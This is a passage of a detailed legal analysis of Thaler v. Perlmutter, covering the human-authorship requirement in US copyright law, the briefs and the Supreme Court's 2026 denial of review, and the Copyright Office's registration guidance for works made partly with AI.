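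The department's answer does not explain why the law requires so little control from a photographer and so much from someone using an image generator. Thaler was in a weak position to make this comparison because he had disclaimed a traditional creative role, but it is much harder to dismiss when the applicant claims to have directed the machine.

### A garden, a book of revelations and a monkey

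The department says appeals courts have "repeatedly rejected efforts to obtain copyright in works allegedly authored by nonhumans", but neither of the two examples it gives quite fits that description.

The first, *Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011), was about an artist's wildflower garden. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois and two neighboring states, said that "authors of copyrightable works must be human". It denied copyright because natural forces had shaped the garden, even if a person had planned the first arrangement of the plants. Millett treats the statement about human authors as a direct holding. But the claimant was human, and nobody claimed the plants were authors. The court's objection was that a person had started a process without determining its result. *Kelley* is therefore less direct authority against a machine author than the quotation suggests,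 and it may be a bigger problem for people who give an AI system a starting instruction and accept the output.

The other example is *Urantia Foundation v. Maaherra* (1997), about a book whose words supposedly came from celestial beings. The Ninth Circuit held that "some element of human creativity must have occurred" for the book to be copyrightable. The department quotes that condition but leaves out that the book met it. As Howell explained, people had chosen the questions for the celestial beings and then selected and arranged the answers, so the court found the book at least partly a product of human creativity. The case supports a human-authorship requirement, but it is an odd example of a court rejecting a copyright claim.

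Millett quotes a different phrase from *Urantia*, that an author must be a "worldly entity". That requirement excludes angels but not computers, so the court's remark about human creativity is the stronger evidence.

Howell found two more cases of this kind. In a 2000 case, a woman had filled nearly thirty notebooks with the words of a "Voice" and revised them with two collaborators. The court upheld the copyright because the editing involved enough human creativity. In a 1941 case, the claimant said the text consisted of letters dictated by a spirit named Phylos the Thibetan. The court found no infringement by a defendant who had copied the spirit's messages but not the claimant's style or arrangement. Thaler resembles the second claimant because he credited the work to something that was not human, and the courts accepted his account.

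The department does not cite *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), the case about a crested macaque that took photographs of himself, although both Howell and Millett do. Its facts are closer to Thaler's than those of the garden or book cases, because the claim was that an animal had made the pictures. The Ninth Circuit decided only that animals cannot sue under the Copyright Act, not whether the photographs had a copyright, which limits the case's value as a precedent on authorship. Its reasoning would still have helped the department, because the judges observed that words in the Act such as "children" and "widow" imply humanity. Millett later drew the same kind of inference about machines.

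### Agency practice since the 1960s

In 1964 the Copyright Office announced that it would register computer programs. In the announcement, as quoted in Mostly IP History's *fifty five years of software copyright* (2019), the Office called it doubtful whether a program was the "writing of an author". In favor of treating programs as such writing, it noted that preparing one usually involves choosing, rejecting, editing and arranging material.

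Human programmers wrote those programs. The Copyright Office (1965) addressed the separate problem of works produced by programs in the annual report of its Examining Division, under the heading "Authorship by computer". The examiners had received an application for a musical composition created by computer in earlier years, and now they had claims for an abstract drawing and several compilations.

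Copyright Office officials decided that they could not refuse a work just because someone had used a computer to make it, since a typewriter is also a machine. The "crucial question" was whether the computer was only an instrument or whether the work was "conceived and executed not by man but by a machine". They expected that many applications would not reveal how the work was made, and that the Office would register works it would have refused had it known. Abbott raised the same concern about concealment in 2019.

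The Register repeated the question more cautiously in the Office's annual report to Congress, published in 1966. The Register wrote that the crucial question "appears to be" whether the work is "basically one of human ...". The department quotes this sentence but replaces "appears to be" with "is". That makes the passage sound more settled than it was, since the Register had introduced it by saying that "difficult questions of authorship are emerging".

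Thaler dismisses the 1966 passage as "the musings of a former Register" and complains that the Office has never explained what it means by the "traditional elements of authorship". The passage does give a list: literary, artistic or musical expression, and elements of selection and arrangement. (When Thaler quotes it, he inserts the words "must be", so that the Register seems to require a machine to carry out these elements.)

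The Office had a firmer rule by 1973, when the first edition of its Compendium excluded material that did not "owe [its] origin to a human agent". The 1984 edition changed "a human agent" to "a human being". Under the current edition, examiners refuse to register works produced by nature, animals or plants, and works produced by a machine without human creative input. The Office's 2023 guidance and 2025 report apply the rule to generative AI.

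The Office has therefore held much the same view for half a century. Millett overstates the authority of that view when she describes the Compendium as "regulations", because Abbott is right that the Compendium lacks the force of law. The Office's consistency is a reason to take its view seriously, but a court still has to decide whether the view is correct.

Millett also relies on the work of the National Commission on New Technological Uses of Copyrighted Works (CONTU), which the department leaves out. Congress created the commission in 1974, partly to study the creation of new works by automatic systems. The Library of Congress published summaries of its meetings before the Copyright Act passed, and Millett notes that no member is recorded suggesting that a computer could be an author. In its final report, the commission found "no reasonable basis" for thinking that a computer contributes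 authorship to a work, and called the computer an "inert instrument", like a camera or a typewriter.

That report came out in 1978, so Congress cannot have relied on it when it passed the Act in 1976. Millett treats it as a record of what people already thought, which is plausible, but silence in some meeting summaries is weak evidence for it. The commission's reasoning also depended on what computers were like at the time. It wrote that a computer does "only what it is directed to do", which few people would say of an image generator.

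CONTU and the Copyright Office disagreed about what machines could do. In 1965 the Office's examiners accepted that a machine might conceive and execute a work, in which case nobody would get a copyright. CONTU saw the computer as a tool that only carries out human directions. Someone who held that view would naturally look for the author among the people who used the computer, as Thaler eventually did when he said he had directed his system. The two bodies had different reasons for rejecting the computer as an author, but the government needed only their shared conclusion.

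### Whether Congress adopted the Office's view

The department uses this history to infer what Congress meant by "author". By 1976, it argues, the Copyright Office had treated authors as human for at least a decade. Congress then used the word again without defining it. Under *Bragdon v. Abbott*, a 1998 disability discrimination case, courts presume that when Congress uses a word with an established meaning in an agency's practice, it intends the word "to be construed in accordance with pre-existing regulatory interpretations". Millett made the same inference from *Sackett v. Environmental Protection Agency*, a 2023 decision that limits it to terms with a "well-settled" meaning.

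It is hard to show that the meaning was well settled for machines. The department's evidence from before 1976 is one tentative passage in an annual report and one line in a manual. Millett argues that the inference applies "with double force" because CONTU agreed with the Office. But Congress had created CONTU to study how copyright should treat works made by automatic systems, which suggests that Congress did not consider the question settled.

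The drafting of an earlier revision bill showed similar caution, according to material on Digital Law Online. The Register explained in 1965 that it would be a mistake to write an explicit provision for "such a new and evolving field" as computer technology, because it might turn out too broad or too narrow. He was discussing the storage and copying of works in computers, not authorship, but his explanation illustrates that lawmakers sometimes leave a subject out of a statute because they are unsure what to do about it.

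Howell cited more direct evidence from 1976, when the House committee wrote that it meant to carry over the existing standard for an original work of authorship "without change". She argued that the previous statute, from 1909, was "unambiguously" limited to human creators because only a "person" could secure a copyright under it. The committee's remark supports continuity, but the word "person" is weaker evidence than Howell claimed because, as in *Reid*, it can include a company.

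Abbott's main reply also relies on *Reid*. One side in that case argued that Congress left "employee" undefined in the 1976 Act because it meant to keep a line of decisions under the 1909 Act. The Court refused to assume so, writing that "Congress' silence is just that—silence". Abbott argues that the same reasoning applies to "author". He adds that Thaler's case was the first in which the Copyright Office published a refusal of an AI-generated work, so Congress had no record of such decisions to approve.

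This is a good answer to the department's inference, and a better one to Millett's further suggestion that Congress has accepted the rule by not changing it since 1976. The appeals court decisions she cites for this date from 1997, 2011 and 2018. But the Court in *Reid* also relied on the text, because the structure of the Act's definitions weighed against the older cases. Here the Act's provisions on lifespans, heirs and machines support the Copyright Office's view, so Abbott can weaken the historical argument but still not overcome the textual one.

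Abbott's last objection is that the inference conflicts with *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the 2024 decision that ended courts' deference to agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous statutes. Courts must now use their own judgment about what a statute means. Abbott says that presuming Congress silently adopted an agency's view restores deference indirectly.

The objection based on *Loper Bright* mostly fails. Millett cited the case herself, said her court would exercise independent judgment, and worked through the statute before turning to the Copyright Office. A court can use the agency's practice as historical evidence of what a word meant to Congress in 1976 without treating the agency's reading as binding. *Loper Bright* would be a problem only if the courts had found the statute unclear and let the Office decide. In practice, it makes the quality of the evidence matter more,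 and the evidence from before 1976 is modest. Millett's ruling can stand without that evidence, because she presented the Office's practice as reinforcing a meaning she had already found in the text.

### Whether the Constitution requires a human author

Millett did not decide the Copyright Office's broader argument that the word "Authors" in the Constitution means human beings. She quoted John Roberts, who wrote as an appeals judge that a court should decide no more than a case requires. Howell discussed the Constitution as background but based her ruling on the Act. In the Supreme Court, the department argued only about the meaning of "author" in the Act.

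The 1884 decision would matter most if a court ever had to decide what "author" means in the Constitution, because Miller was interpreting the Constitution when he tied authorship to "intellectual conceptions" and to ideas in a mind. The Copyright Office, in refusing Thaler's application, also quoted the *Trade-Mark Cases* of 1879, in which the Supreme Court linked protection to "the creative powers of the mind". The Court struck down a federal trademark law in those cases because the Constitution's copyright clause did not authorize it, so the clause does limit Congress.

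Miller's reasoning could also support the other side. He said that both "author" and "writing" could bear "a more enlarged definition" than the narrow literary one, and he gave great weight to how Congress had understood its own power. A court that followed him might uphold a statute that expressly protected machine-made works, on the ground that Congress had judged such protection useful to the public. No such statute exists, and none of these decisions considered one.

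Congress can remove the human-author requirement by amending the Copyright Act only if the Constitution does not also impose it. If the Constitution does, Congress would have to try another power to protect works with no human author, such as its authority over interstate commerce, which now supports federal trademark law. Millett left more capable creative machines for Congress and the Copyright Office to deal with, and she seems to have assumed that Congress could extend copyright to the machines' work. Under the Copyright Office's constitutional argument, Congress could not.

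## Why the government asked the Court not to hear the case, and how the Court responded

Millett had left the constitutional question open, and the Supreme Court could have considered it along with the meaning of the Act if four justices had voted to hear the case. Sauer had to persuade the justices that the case was not worth hearing, and he began by rewriting the question.

### Two versions of the question

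A petition and a brief in opposition each open with a "question presented", which states the issue that side's lawyers think the justices would decide. The two versions in this case differ in almost every phrase.

| | Thaler's petition | The government's brief |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | "works outputted by an AI system" | "an image" |
| What is missing | "a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person" | an identified "human author" |
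| What the Court would decide | whether the works "can be copyrighted" | whether the appeals court "correctly upheld" a refusal to register |

Thaler's question covered everything that AI systems produce, so any answer would have affected many people. He widened it further by asking about works without a "direct" and "traditional" human contribution. Someone who types instructions into an image generator and picks the best result has arguably contributed something, but not directly or in the traditional way, so the Court's answer might have helped or hurt all such users. Abbott defended the wording in his reply as "the language of the Copyright Office's own test", since the Office refuses works whose "traditional elements of authorship" came from a machine.

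The Department of Justice's version concerned a single picture and left out how it was made. Its key phrase, "had been identified", shifts the issue from how Thaler made the picture to what he told the Copyright Office about it. A justice who thought that most people who use AI are authors could still agree that the Office was right to refuse an application that named no human author.

The phrase "correctly upheld" also makes the case look narrower. Thaler asked for a rule, but the department asked only whether one court had reached the right result, and the Supreme Court rarely takes a case just to check that.

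The department's version is closer to what Millett decided, because her ruling was about an application that listed a machine as the sole author. But it makes it sound as if Thaler had left the author field blank, when he had named the Creativity Machine and the parties had spent years arguing over whether it could count as an author.

### The reasons against review

The department relied heavily on the fact that no federal appeals court has ruled the way Thaler wants. The Copyright Act applies nationwide, so if appeals courts read it differently, the same picture could be under copyright in Chicago but not in San Francisco, and only the Supreme Court could resolve the conflict.

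Abbott answered that there could not be a conflict yet, because Thaler's case involved the first published refusal to register an AI-generated work and the first court challenge to such a refusal. But that is also a good reason to wait until other judges have considered the problem.

Abbott argued that the case was urgent because a later correction would come too late. In the petition, Thaler warned that by then the Copyright Office would have "irreversibly and negatively impacted" the development and creative use of AI. Abbott also treated the more generous laws of the United Kingdom and China as a kind of split, though the Supreme Court can't resolve differences between countries' statutes.

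The department also argued that the ruling was narrow. It told the Court that Thaler "vastly overstates the significance of this case", because people who use AI as a tool can still register what they create. Abbott disputed this. He wrote that the Office makes applicants disclaim the parts of a work that AI generated, so an applicant whose whole image came from an AI system has nothing left to register. He called this "what amounts to a per se rule", one that applies whatever the facts.

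To prove this, he cited two refusals in which people had written hundreds of prompts for their images. These were awkward examples for him to choose. He told the justices that the human involvement in them went "far beyond the involvement in the present case". If the Court wanted to decide how much a person has to do, it would do better to wait for a case like those.

Both sides also argued about whether Thaler's case was a good "vehicle", the lawyers' term for a case that lets the Court reach a legal question without obstacles. Thaler had presented his disclaimer of traditional authorship as an advantage. The department replied that, because of the disclaimer, the Court could not use the case to decide how much human input is enough.

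Thaler and the government were both right, but about different questions. The case was a clean test of whether a machine can be an author, but it was nearly useless for deciding when a person who uses a machine is one. Thaler's evidence of the case's importance was mostly about such people. He predicted that the "vast majority" of commercial works registered for copyright would soon rely at least partly on generative AI, and he listed programs such as Adobe Photoshop and Canva, whose users rarely want to name the software as the author.

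### Owning the machine

Besides arguing that the machine was an author and that the picture was a work made for hire, Thaler argued in the petition that he owned the picture through accession, an old rule that gives the owner of property whatever that property produces. Under this rule, the owner of a cow owns her calf, and the owner of a riverbank owns the soil the river gradually adds to it. Thaler noted that courts had also applied the rule to interest on money. He quoted a sixth-century Irish king, Diarmed, as ruling that "to every cow belongs her calf, therefore to every book belongs its copy". On this theory, whoever owns an AI system owns its pictures and the copyright in them.

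The Department of Justice responded by citing section 202 of the Act, which distinguishes owning a copyright from owning an object that embodies the work. Someone who buys a painting can hang or sell it, but does not gain the right to print posters of it. The department accepted that owning the Creativity Machine might entitle Thaler to any physical copies it made, but said that whether he had the copyright depended on whether he was the author.

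Section 202 does not quite fit the facts. Congress wrote it about objects that carry the work, such as canvases and prints, but Thaler relied on owning the tool that produced the work. Section 201(a) is the better answer because it gives the copyright initially to the author. If owning the tool were enough, someone who lent a friend a camera would own the copyright in all the friend's photographs.

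King Diarmed's ruling is also a poor precedent for Thaler because it gave the owner of a book a right over copies of it, the rule Congress rejected in section 202.

Accession has a more basic problem here. A calf exists regardless of the law and somebody has to own it, but a picture can exist without a copyright, which exists only where Congress has granted one.

The department also said, mistakenly, that the lower courts had found that Thaler "failed to preserve" his ownership argument. Thaler had relied on owning the machine since his original application, and Howell set the theory aside because there was no copyright for him to receive, not because he had raised it too late. Millett did not discuss accession. The passages the department cites are about a different claim, that Thaler had helped make the picture.

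### Building and using the machine

That other claim was the stronger of the two. Thaler said that he was the picture's author because he had built the Creativity Machine and used it to make the picture. He lost the claim through forfeiture, the rule that a party who fails to raise an argument at the right stage gives it up. (The judges called it waiver.)

He forfeited it before the Copyright Office and again on appeal. He contested Howell's finding in only one sentence of his opening brief, calling it "based on a misunderstanding of the record below". Millett dismissed this as a "bare and conclusory assertion".

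The justices would therefore have had to undo two procedural rulings before they could consider whether Thaler was the author. He did not ask them to in his petition.

Abbott first gave a real answer in a footnote to his reply, the last paper he filed before the Court's decision. He argued that the Office had to consider everything in Thaler's two requests for reconsideration, and that these had described Thaler as the machine's user and programmer. They had done so only to support his claim to own any copyright, not to claim that he had made the picture.

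### What "traditional" leaves out

In the reply, Abbott also accused the government of misquoting his client. He wrote that Thaler had disclaimed only "traditional human authorship", and never all human contribution. The department had attributed to Thaler a statement that the picture involved no "creative contribution from a human actor", but those words came from the Copyright Office.

Abbott is right about who wrote them. They come from the Review Board's 2022 letter, in which the Board summarized Thaler's position. The summary was fair, though, because Abbott had said on the application and in both requests for reconsideration that the machine worked autonomously.

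Thaler's own petition is even harder to reconcile with the reply. Recounting the case's history, he reported without objection that the Office had accepted that AI made the picture "without any creative contribution from a human actor". Later in the petition, he wrote that "the AI performed the traditional elements of authorship".

The Register's 1960s list of the elements of authorship includes artistic expression, selection and arrangement. If the machine supplied all of these, Thaler's only contribution was to build the machine and set it to work. Building a camera doesn't make its manufacturer the author of the photographs other people take with it, and in 1884 the Supreme Court looked for much more from Sarony than operating a camera.

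The word "traditional" also created a problem for Thaler. If he had contributed nothing creative, the case was as narrow as the department said. If he had made an untraditional creative contribution, someone would have to establish what it was, and the case would involve a factual dispute, though he had promised the justices it had none.

### From the waiver to the conference

The government at first waived its right to respond to the petition, on 28 October 2025, according to the case file on SCOTUSblog. The winning side often does this when it expects the Court to turn a petition down. On 25 November, the Court sent the papers to the justices for their private conference of 12 December.

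A day later, on 26 November, the Court asked the government for a response. *U.S. Supreme Court could take up its first AI case* (2026), on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, explains that a single justice can make such a request. The post interprets the request as a sign that the justices would at least not dismiss the case out of hand.

The government's response was due on 26 December 2025. In a letter of 18 December, Sauer (2025) asked for another month because of "the heavy press of earlier assigned cases". The Court agreed, and he filed the brief on 23 January 2026, three days before the new deadline.

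The Justice Department would have been content to file nothing, but it wrote the brief because the Court had asked for an answer. It used the brief to defend a refusal that the Copyright Office had made final in 2022, under a different president.

Abbott filed his reply on 9 February, and the justices were scheduled to consider the case at their conference on 27 February. That day, ChatGPT Is Eating the World gave reasons they might take it, including the case's importance to the creative and software industries and the room on the Court's docket.

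### Who else wrote to the Court

People with an interest in a case can file an amicus ("friend of the court") brief to advise the justices. Nobody filed one supporting the government. Three briefs supported the Court taking the case, but only one clearly supported a ruling for Thaler.

Yanisky-Ravid, Lessig and colleagues (2025), a group of 14 professors, researchers and attorneys, argued in *Brief of Amici Curiae Prof. Shlomit Yanisky-Ravid* that the Copyright Office's guidance was too vague for applicants to follow, and that refusing protection would particularly harm small businesses, individual creators and people with disabilities. They accepted the rule on works made for hire as a possible route to copyright. They also argued that an AI system could count as an author if it did "the Lion's share of work". This went further than Thaler needed, since he wanted the copyright for himself.

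Two conservative groups also filed a brief, labeled on its cover as supporting Thaler. In *Brief of Amici Curiae Phyllis Schlafly Eagles*, their lawyer, Schlafly (2025), asked the justices to decide whether the Constitution allows copyright in works made entirely by AI. He saw "strong arguments on both sides", but most of the arguments he made were against Thaler. He worried that owners of AI systems would flood the courts with automatically generated infringement suits, and that human authors would lose work to "AI-owned copyrights".

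Schlafly complained that Millett had based her ruling on the statute alone. Lobbyists could therefore ask Congress to redefine "author", he argued, and professional writers could not be sure that the rule would last. He suggested that the Court might affirm the result on different grounds. His complaint was a clearer reason for review than most of Thaler's, but Millett had not decided the constitutional question, and the Supreme Court generally prefers to review questions that lower courts have already decided. Schlafly seems to have seen this difficulty, because he also proposed the alternative of sending the case back for a ruling on the Constitution.

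The third brief, *Brief of Professor Lea Bishop as Amicus Curiae* (Bishop, 2026), supported neither side. Bishop, a law professor, dismissed machine authorship as a question with "an easy answer", because only legal persons can hold property. She wanted the Court to decide whether people who create with generative software are authors, and she thought even a simple prompt could be creative enough.

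Bishop also argued that the Office should return to its old "rule of doubt" and leave new questions of law to judges. Under that rule, which she traces to a 1950 manual, examiners registered a work if a court might reasonably find it copyrightable, regardless of their own view. The Office later narrowed the rule.

She considered Thaler's case a cleaner test case than *Allen v. Perlmutter*, a lawsuit that Abbott had filed in Colorado in 2024 for an artist who had used more than 600 prompts. She feared that the artist's effort might distract a court from the question of originality. But her preference depends on reading Thaler's case as one about a person who operates software, and Thaler had forfeited that claim.

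The Court never considered Professor Lea Bishop's arguments as part of the case. It did not accept her brief when she first submitted it in January. She then prepared a request to file late, *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Professor Lea Bishop* (Bishop, 2026), but the docket shows that her brief arrived on 8 March, six days after the Court had declined to hear the case.

### Thaler's request to wait

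Thaler told the justices that the question needed an answer "today, not years from now". Three weeks later, in a letter of 30 October, he asked them to put his petition on hold and wait for two cases about the president's power to dismiss officials, one of which concerned Perlmutter herself (Abbott, 2025, *Request to Hold Petition for Certiorari in Thaler v. Perlmutter*).

President Trump had dismissed the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden, in May 2025. Perlmutter was dismissed two days later and sued. According to her lawyers at Munger, Tolles & Olson, in *Supreme Court Leaves in Place Injunction*, she argued that only the Librarian can remove the Register, and that Todd Blanche, the Justice Department official who tried to dismiss her, was not lawfully serving as acting Librarian. The appeals court in Washington ordered the government to leave her in office while the suit went on.

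In October the government asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order. The Solicitor General's *Application to Stay the Interlocutory Injunction* (2025) calls it "improper judicial interference with the President's power to remove executive officers". In *Blanche v. Perlmutter*, Sauer was therefore trying to remove Perlmutter from her job while his office represented her in Thaler's case.

The other case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, was about a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) whom Trump had dismissed even though the law protected commissioners from removal without cause.

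Abbott gave the Court several reasons to wait. He wrote that Perlmutter's dismissal appeared to be connected to her views on AI and copyright, that the administration had criticized her policies, and that an immediate ruling might entrench rules the government would soon change. He also thought the litigation over her removal might clarify who the proper respondent was.

The Department of Justice answered in a footnote that the Review Board had made its decision in February 2022, years before either removal case arose, so neither outcome could affect whether the decision was right. That was reason enough to deny the request. Thaler had sued Perlmutter in her official capacity, so a new Register would have taken her place in the case. A new Register might have changed the Office's policy, but could not have changed the Copyright Act, on which Millett had based her ruling. By January, the administration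 that wanted to remove Perlmutter had signed a brief defending her Office's rule.

The justices put Perlmutter's own case on hold. In the Supreme Court's *Order List* (2025) for 26 November, the day they asked for a response to Thaler, they deferred the government's application until they had decided *Slaughter* and another removal case, *Trump v. Cook*. Justice Clarence Thomas would have granted the application at once. The Court dealt with Thaler's petition without waiting for those decisions.

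Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026) reports that the government won *Slaughter* 6–3 on 29 June 2026. The Court held that the limits on removing FTC commissioners were unconstitutional. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* reports that the Court also overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the precedent that had supported such limits.

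Perlmutter nevertheless kept her job for the time being. On 30 June the justices refused to suspend the order protecting her. Roll Call's *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job* (2026) describes their decision as unsigned and two sentences long. IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Trump’s Bid to Oust Perlmutter for Now* (2026) quotes them as adding that it was "not a ruling on the merits", and her lawsuit continued. If the Court had granted Thaler's request, he would have waited another four months for two orders that had nothing to do with copyright.

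### What the denial means

The Court denied Thaler's petition on 2 March 2026 without giving reasons. In March 2023 he had petitioned it in *Thaler v. Vidal* to decide whether an AI system can be the inventor named on a patent, and the Court declined that case too. The Department of Justice noted that denial in a footnote. The patent case was harder for him because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", whereas the Copyright Act does not define "author".

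Neither denial was a ruling on the law. As Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1923, refusing certiorari "imports no expression of opinion upon the merits of the case". It means only that fewer than four justices voted to hear Thaler's appeal. Their reasons are not public. Some may have agreed with Millett, while others may have been deterred by the forfeited claims or preferred to wait until more courts had ruled.

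Reports that the Supreme Court "confirmed" or "upheld" the human-authorship requirement are therefore wrong. One article on Mondaq, a website that republishes legal commentary, accurately describes the Court as leaving Millett's opinion "standing, and unaddressed by the Supreme Court". Another Mondaq article, *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Thaler v. Perlmutter*, goes too far in claiming that the denial "does reinforce a foundational principle" of copyright law, because the denial did not change the principle's legal authority.

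The denial ended Thaler's case, so the refusal to register "A Recent Entrance to Paradise" stands and the picture has no copyright in the United States. Millett's opinion still binds the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., and later panels of her own court. Courts elsewhere in the country, including the Colorado court hearing *Allen v. Perlmutter*, may find the opinion persuasive but do not have to follow it. The Copyright Office applies the same rule to applicants everywhere.

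## How the Copyright Office treats works made partly with AI

The Department of Justice told the Supreme Court that an applicant who used AI can still get a copyright. That position rests on guidance the Copyright Office issued in March 2023 and its January 2025 report on copyrightability. Under both, a person can hold a copyright in a work that contains AI material, but the copyright may not cover everything in the work.

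### Creative control

By early 2023 examiners were receiving applications that named AI systems as authors or co-authors, and others that mentioned AI only in a work's title or acknowledgments. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) gave them a test. What matters is how far a human had creative control over the work's expression and "actually formed" its traditional elements. (That phrase goes back to the English case about the photograph of the cricketers.)

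The guidance gives the example of someone who asks a text generator for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. She can expect a poem on that subject in roughly that style, but the system determines the rhymes, the words in each line and the structure, so she has no copyright in the result.

The Department of Justice told the Court that the guidance treats AI as a creative tool like guitar pedals or cameras. This description is a little more favorable to AI than the guidance itself, which gives guitar pedals and Adobe Photoshop as examples of ordinary tools but warns in a footnote that edits made with Photoshop's AI features have to pass the same test as other AI output.

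The Office then asked the public for comments and received more than 10,000, about half of them on copyrightability. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (U.S. Copyright Office, 2025) distinguishes between using AI as a tool to assist human creativity and using it as a substitute for that creativity. Commenters had worried about routine uses such as removing a crowd from a shot or making an actor look younger, and the Office agreed that such assistance doesn't limit copyright. Asking a chatbot for song ideas or a rough outline doesn't limit it either, if the author then writes the work herself. Uses in which the AI system makes the expressive choices require further analysis.

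Whether an AI system is a tool or a stand-in depends on how people use it, so the same program can be either, or both in one work. A film with AI-generated backgrounds is copyrightable as a film, even though the backgrounds on their own are not. The distinction is therefore not much help to an examiner, who still has to ask, for each element, whether a person determined what it expresses.

### Filling in the form

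Senior registration officials Robert Kasunic and Erik Bertin worked through hypothetical applications in a June 2023 webinar. The transcript, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Application Process for Registration of Works with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (2023), is the most practical account of what the Office wants.

The applicant uses the Standard Application, because the shorter forms have no field for disclaiming AI material. She names only the human author. Under the guidance, applicants should not list an AI system, or the company behind it, just because they used it. She then briefly states what the human created. The "Limitation of Claim" screen has one space for the material she excludes and another for the new material she is registering.

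She has to exclude AI material only if there is more than a de minimis, or trivial, amount of it. To find out, she imagines that a person had made the AI portion and asks whether that portion could have had a copyright of its own. The officials applied this to their examples:

- A publisher uses AI to check a textbook's spelling, number its pages and generate a table of contents. It discloses nothing.
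- The producers of a reality show use AI to blur faces and license plates. They disclose nothing either.
- A children's author who gets stuck on his rhyming couplets has AI write two lines for him, six or seven times. He must disclaim those lines.
- A film director uses AI to recreate the New York skyline and produce some special effects. She must disclaim them.

The standard comes from *Feist*, the telephone-directory case. Its low threshold for creativity normally benefits authors, but here it works against them, because even a modest AI picture would meet it if a person had drawn the picture. When an audience member asked for an exact threshold, Kasunic replied that no rule on the number of words, pixels or notes was possible.

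The disclaimer can be as short as "Some text generated by AI," and the Office doesn't ask for a list of every use. The applicant still submits the complete work, including the AI material. If the claim is unclear, an examiner writes to the applicant. If the Office registers the claim, the certificate covers the new material the applicant identified, but not what she excluded.

Applicants who fail to disclose AI material can lose the benefit of registration. The Office may cancel the certificate, and a court may disregard it if the applicant knowingly gave inaccurate information and the Office would have refused registration had it known the truth. The guidance lets people correct an earlier registration by filing a supplementary one. But the Office still depends mostly on what applicants tell it, as Abbott complained in 2019.

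### What the disclaimer is for

Before the Office applied disclaimers to AI output, applicants had to use them to exclude material that was previously published, previously registered, in the public domain or owned by someone else. Kasunic described AI output as a fifth category.

A week before Sauer filed his brief, the government defended the practice to the federal court in Colorado. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) relies on section 409(10) of the Act, which lets the Register ask for any information bearing on a copyright's "existence, ownership, or duration". It also cites a 2018 ruling that upheld a refusal to register when the applicant would not drop an unprotectable claim. These are sound grounds for requiring disclosure, but they don't settle whether the Office is right about which material can't be copyrighted.

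The Office asks for too little detail for a disclaimer to give courts and the public the clear, reliable record that the same filing describes. Bertin described the disclaimer more modestly, as "a flag on the registration". The certificate for the children's book would show that AI wrote some of the text, but not which couplets. Anyone who wanted to copy a couplet, and any judge deciding whether that was infringement, would need other evidence of who wrote it.

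Kasunic also suggested a way to avoid disclaimers. If a novelist writes in Spanish and has AI translate the book into English, she can register the Spanish text. The AI translation has no copyright of its own, but it still contains her expression, so she can sue someone who copies it for copying her story.

### Drawings that show through

The same reasoning applies to pictures. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a masklike face with rosebuds and stems in a pen-and-paper style, then gave the drawing to an image generator with a prompt asking for a photorealistic "young cyborg woman". The result, "Rose Enigma", looks three-dimensional and lit like a film still, but the outline of the mask, the position of the features and the arrangement of the stems recognizably come from the drawing.

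Kashtanova disclaimed the nonhuman expression, including the realistic lips and the lighting, and the U.S. Copyright Office registered the rest. The Office says it limited the certificate to "unaltered human pictorial authorship that is clearly perceptible in the deposit", meaning the parts of the drawing still visible in the submitted image.

The Review Board refused to register another work, "Suryast", in December 2023. The applicant had used an AI app to apply the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* to a photograph, and the Board found that he had too little creative control over the output. According to the Office's 2025 report, the outcome differed from that of "Rose Enigma" because the photograph, unlike the drawing in that case, was not clearly visible in the result.

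Protection therefore depends on how closely the output follows the human's original work. An artist who supplies a detailed original can lose her claim to the output if the system changes the original heavily, but she keeps any copyright she already had in it.

### Zarya of the Dawn

Kashtanova had already been through a harder case over *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with a human-written story and pictures from Midjourney, an AI image generator. The application named a human author and didn't mention AI, and the Office registered the whole book. Then Kashtanova announced on social media that the Office had registered AI artwork. The Office saw the announcement and asked for more information.

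On 21 February 2023 the Copyright Office canceled the certificate and issued a narrower one. The new registration covers the text and the way Kashtanova selected, coordinated and arranged the words and pictures, but not the individual images.

The arrangement qualified because the Copyright Act protects compilations. A person who chooses and arranges material creatively gets a copyright in the arrangement, even if nobody owns the material. The Office found "creative choices" in the selection of the images and their placement with the text on each page. The Ninth Circuit had treated the book of celestial revelations in much the same way.

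The Copyright Office denied protection to the images because Kashtanova had made them by prompting Midjourney. It found that none of her prompts determined what the software produced. In his reply to the justices, Abbott emphasized the "hundreds or thousands of descriptive prompts" behind the images.

The Office generally will not register an arrangement of only two or three elements, so someone who puts a single AI picture beside a poem can register little beyond the poem.

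### Ten minutes on a slice of cheese

A person can also change AI output after the machine has produced it. The 2025 report treats such edits much like changes to an older work. They can have a copyright if they are creative enough, and the copyright covers only what the person added. (Strictly, the edited version isn't a "derivative work", because AI output isn't a "work of authorship" from which anything can derive.)

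Many image generators now have editing tools. In Midjourney, a user can mark part of a picture and have the system redraw only that part from a new prompt. The report reproduces Midjourney's demonstration, in which a trail through a meadow becomes a stream. The Office says that tools like this, unlike prompts alone, can let the user control "the selection and placement of individual creative elements".

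The distinction is narrow. The new stream still comes from a prompt, and in the Office's view the user doesn't control how it looks. But she has decided where it goes and what is next to it. If she makes enough of these choices, she may have composed a picture in which every part is AI-generated.

"A Single Piece of American Cheese" met that threshold. Kent Keirsey, the chief executive of the AI image platform Invoke, made it by altering an entirely AI-generated picture. The Office refused the application in August 2024 but registered the picture on 30 January 2025. Patry Copyright Blog's *Cheese and AI* (2025) shows the two versions side by side, acknowledges that there is "not much difference" between them, and reports that the alterations took only ten minutes.

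Invoke's copyright claim in the picture covers only the selection, coordination and arrangement of AI-generated material, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI-generated image received copyright registration based on “selection, coordination, and arrangement”* (2025). Invoke is the legal author because a human employee made the picture as a work made for hire. The blog calls it the first AI-generated image the Office has registered, which is right only if one excludes "Rose Enigma", where the Office could rely on a drawing.

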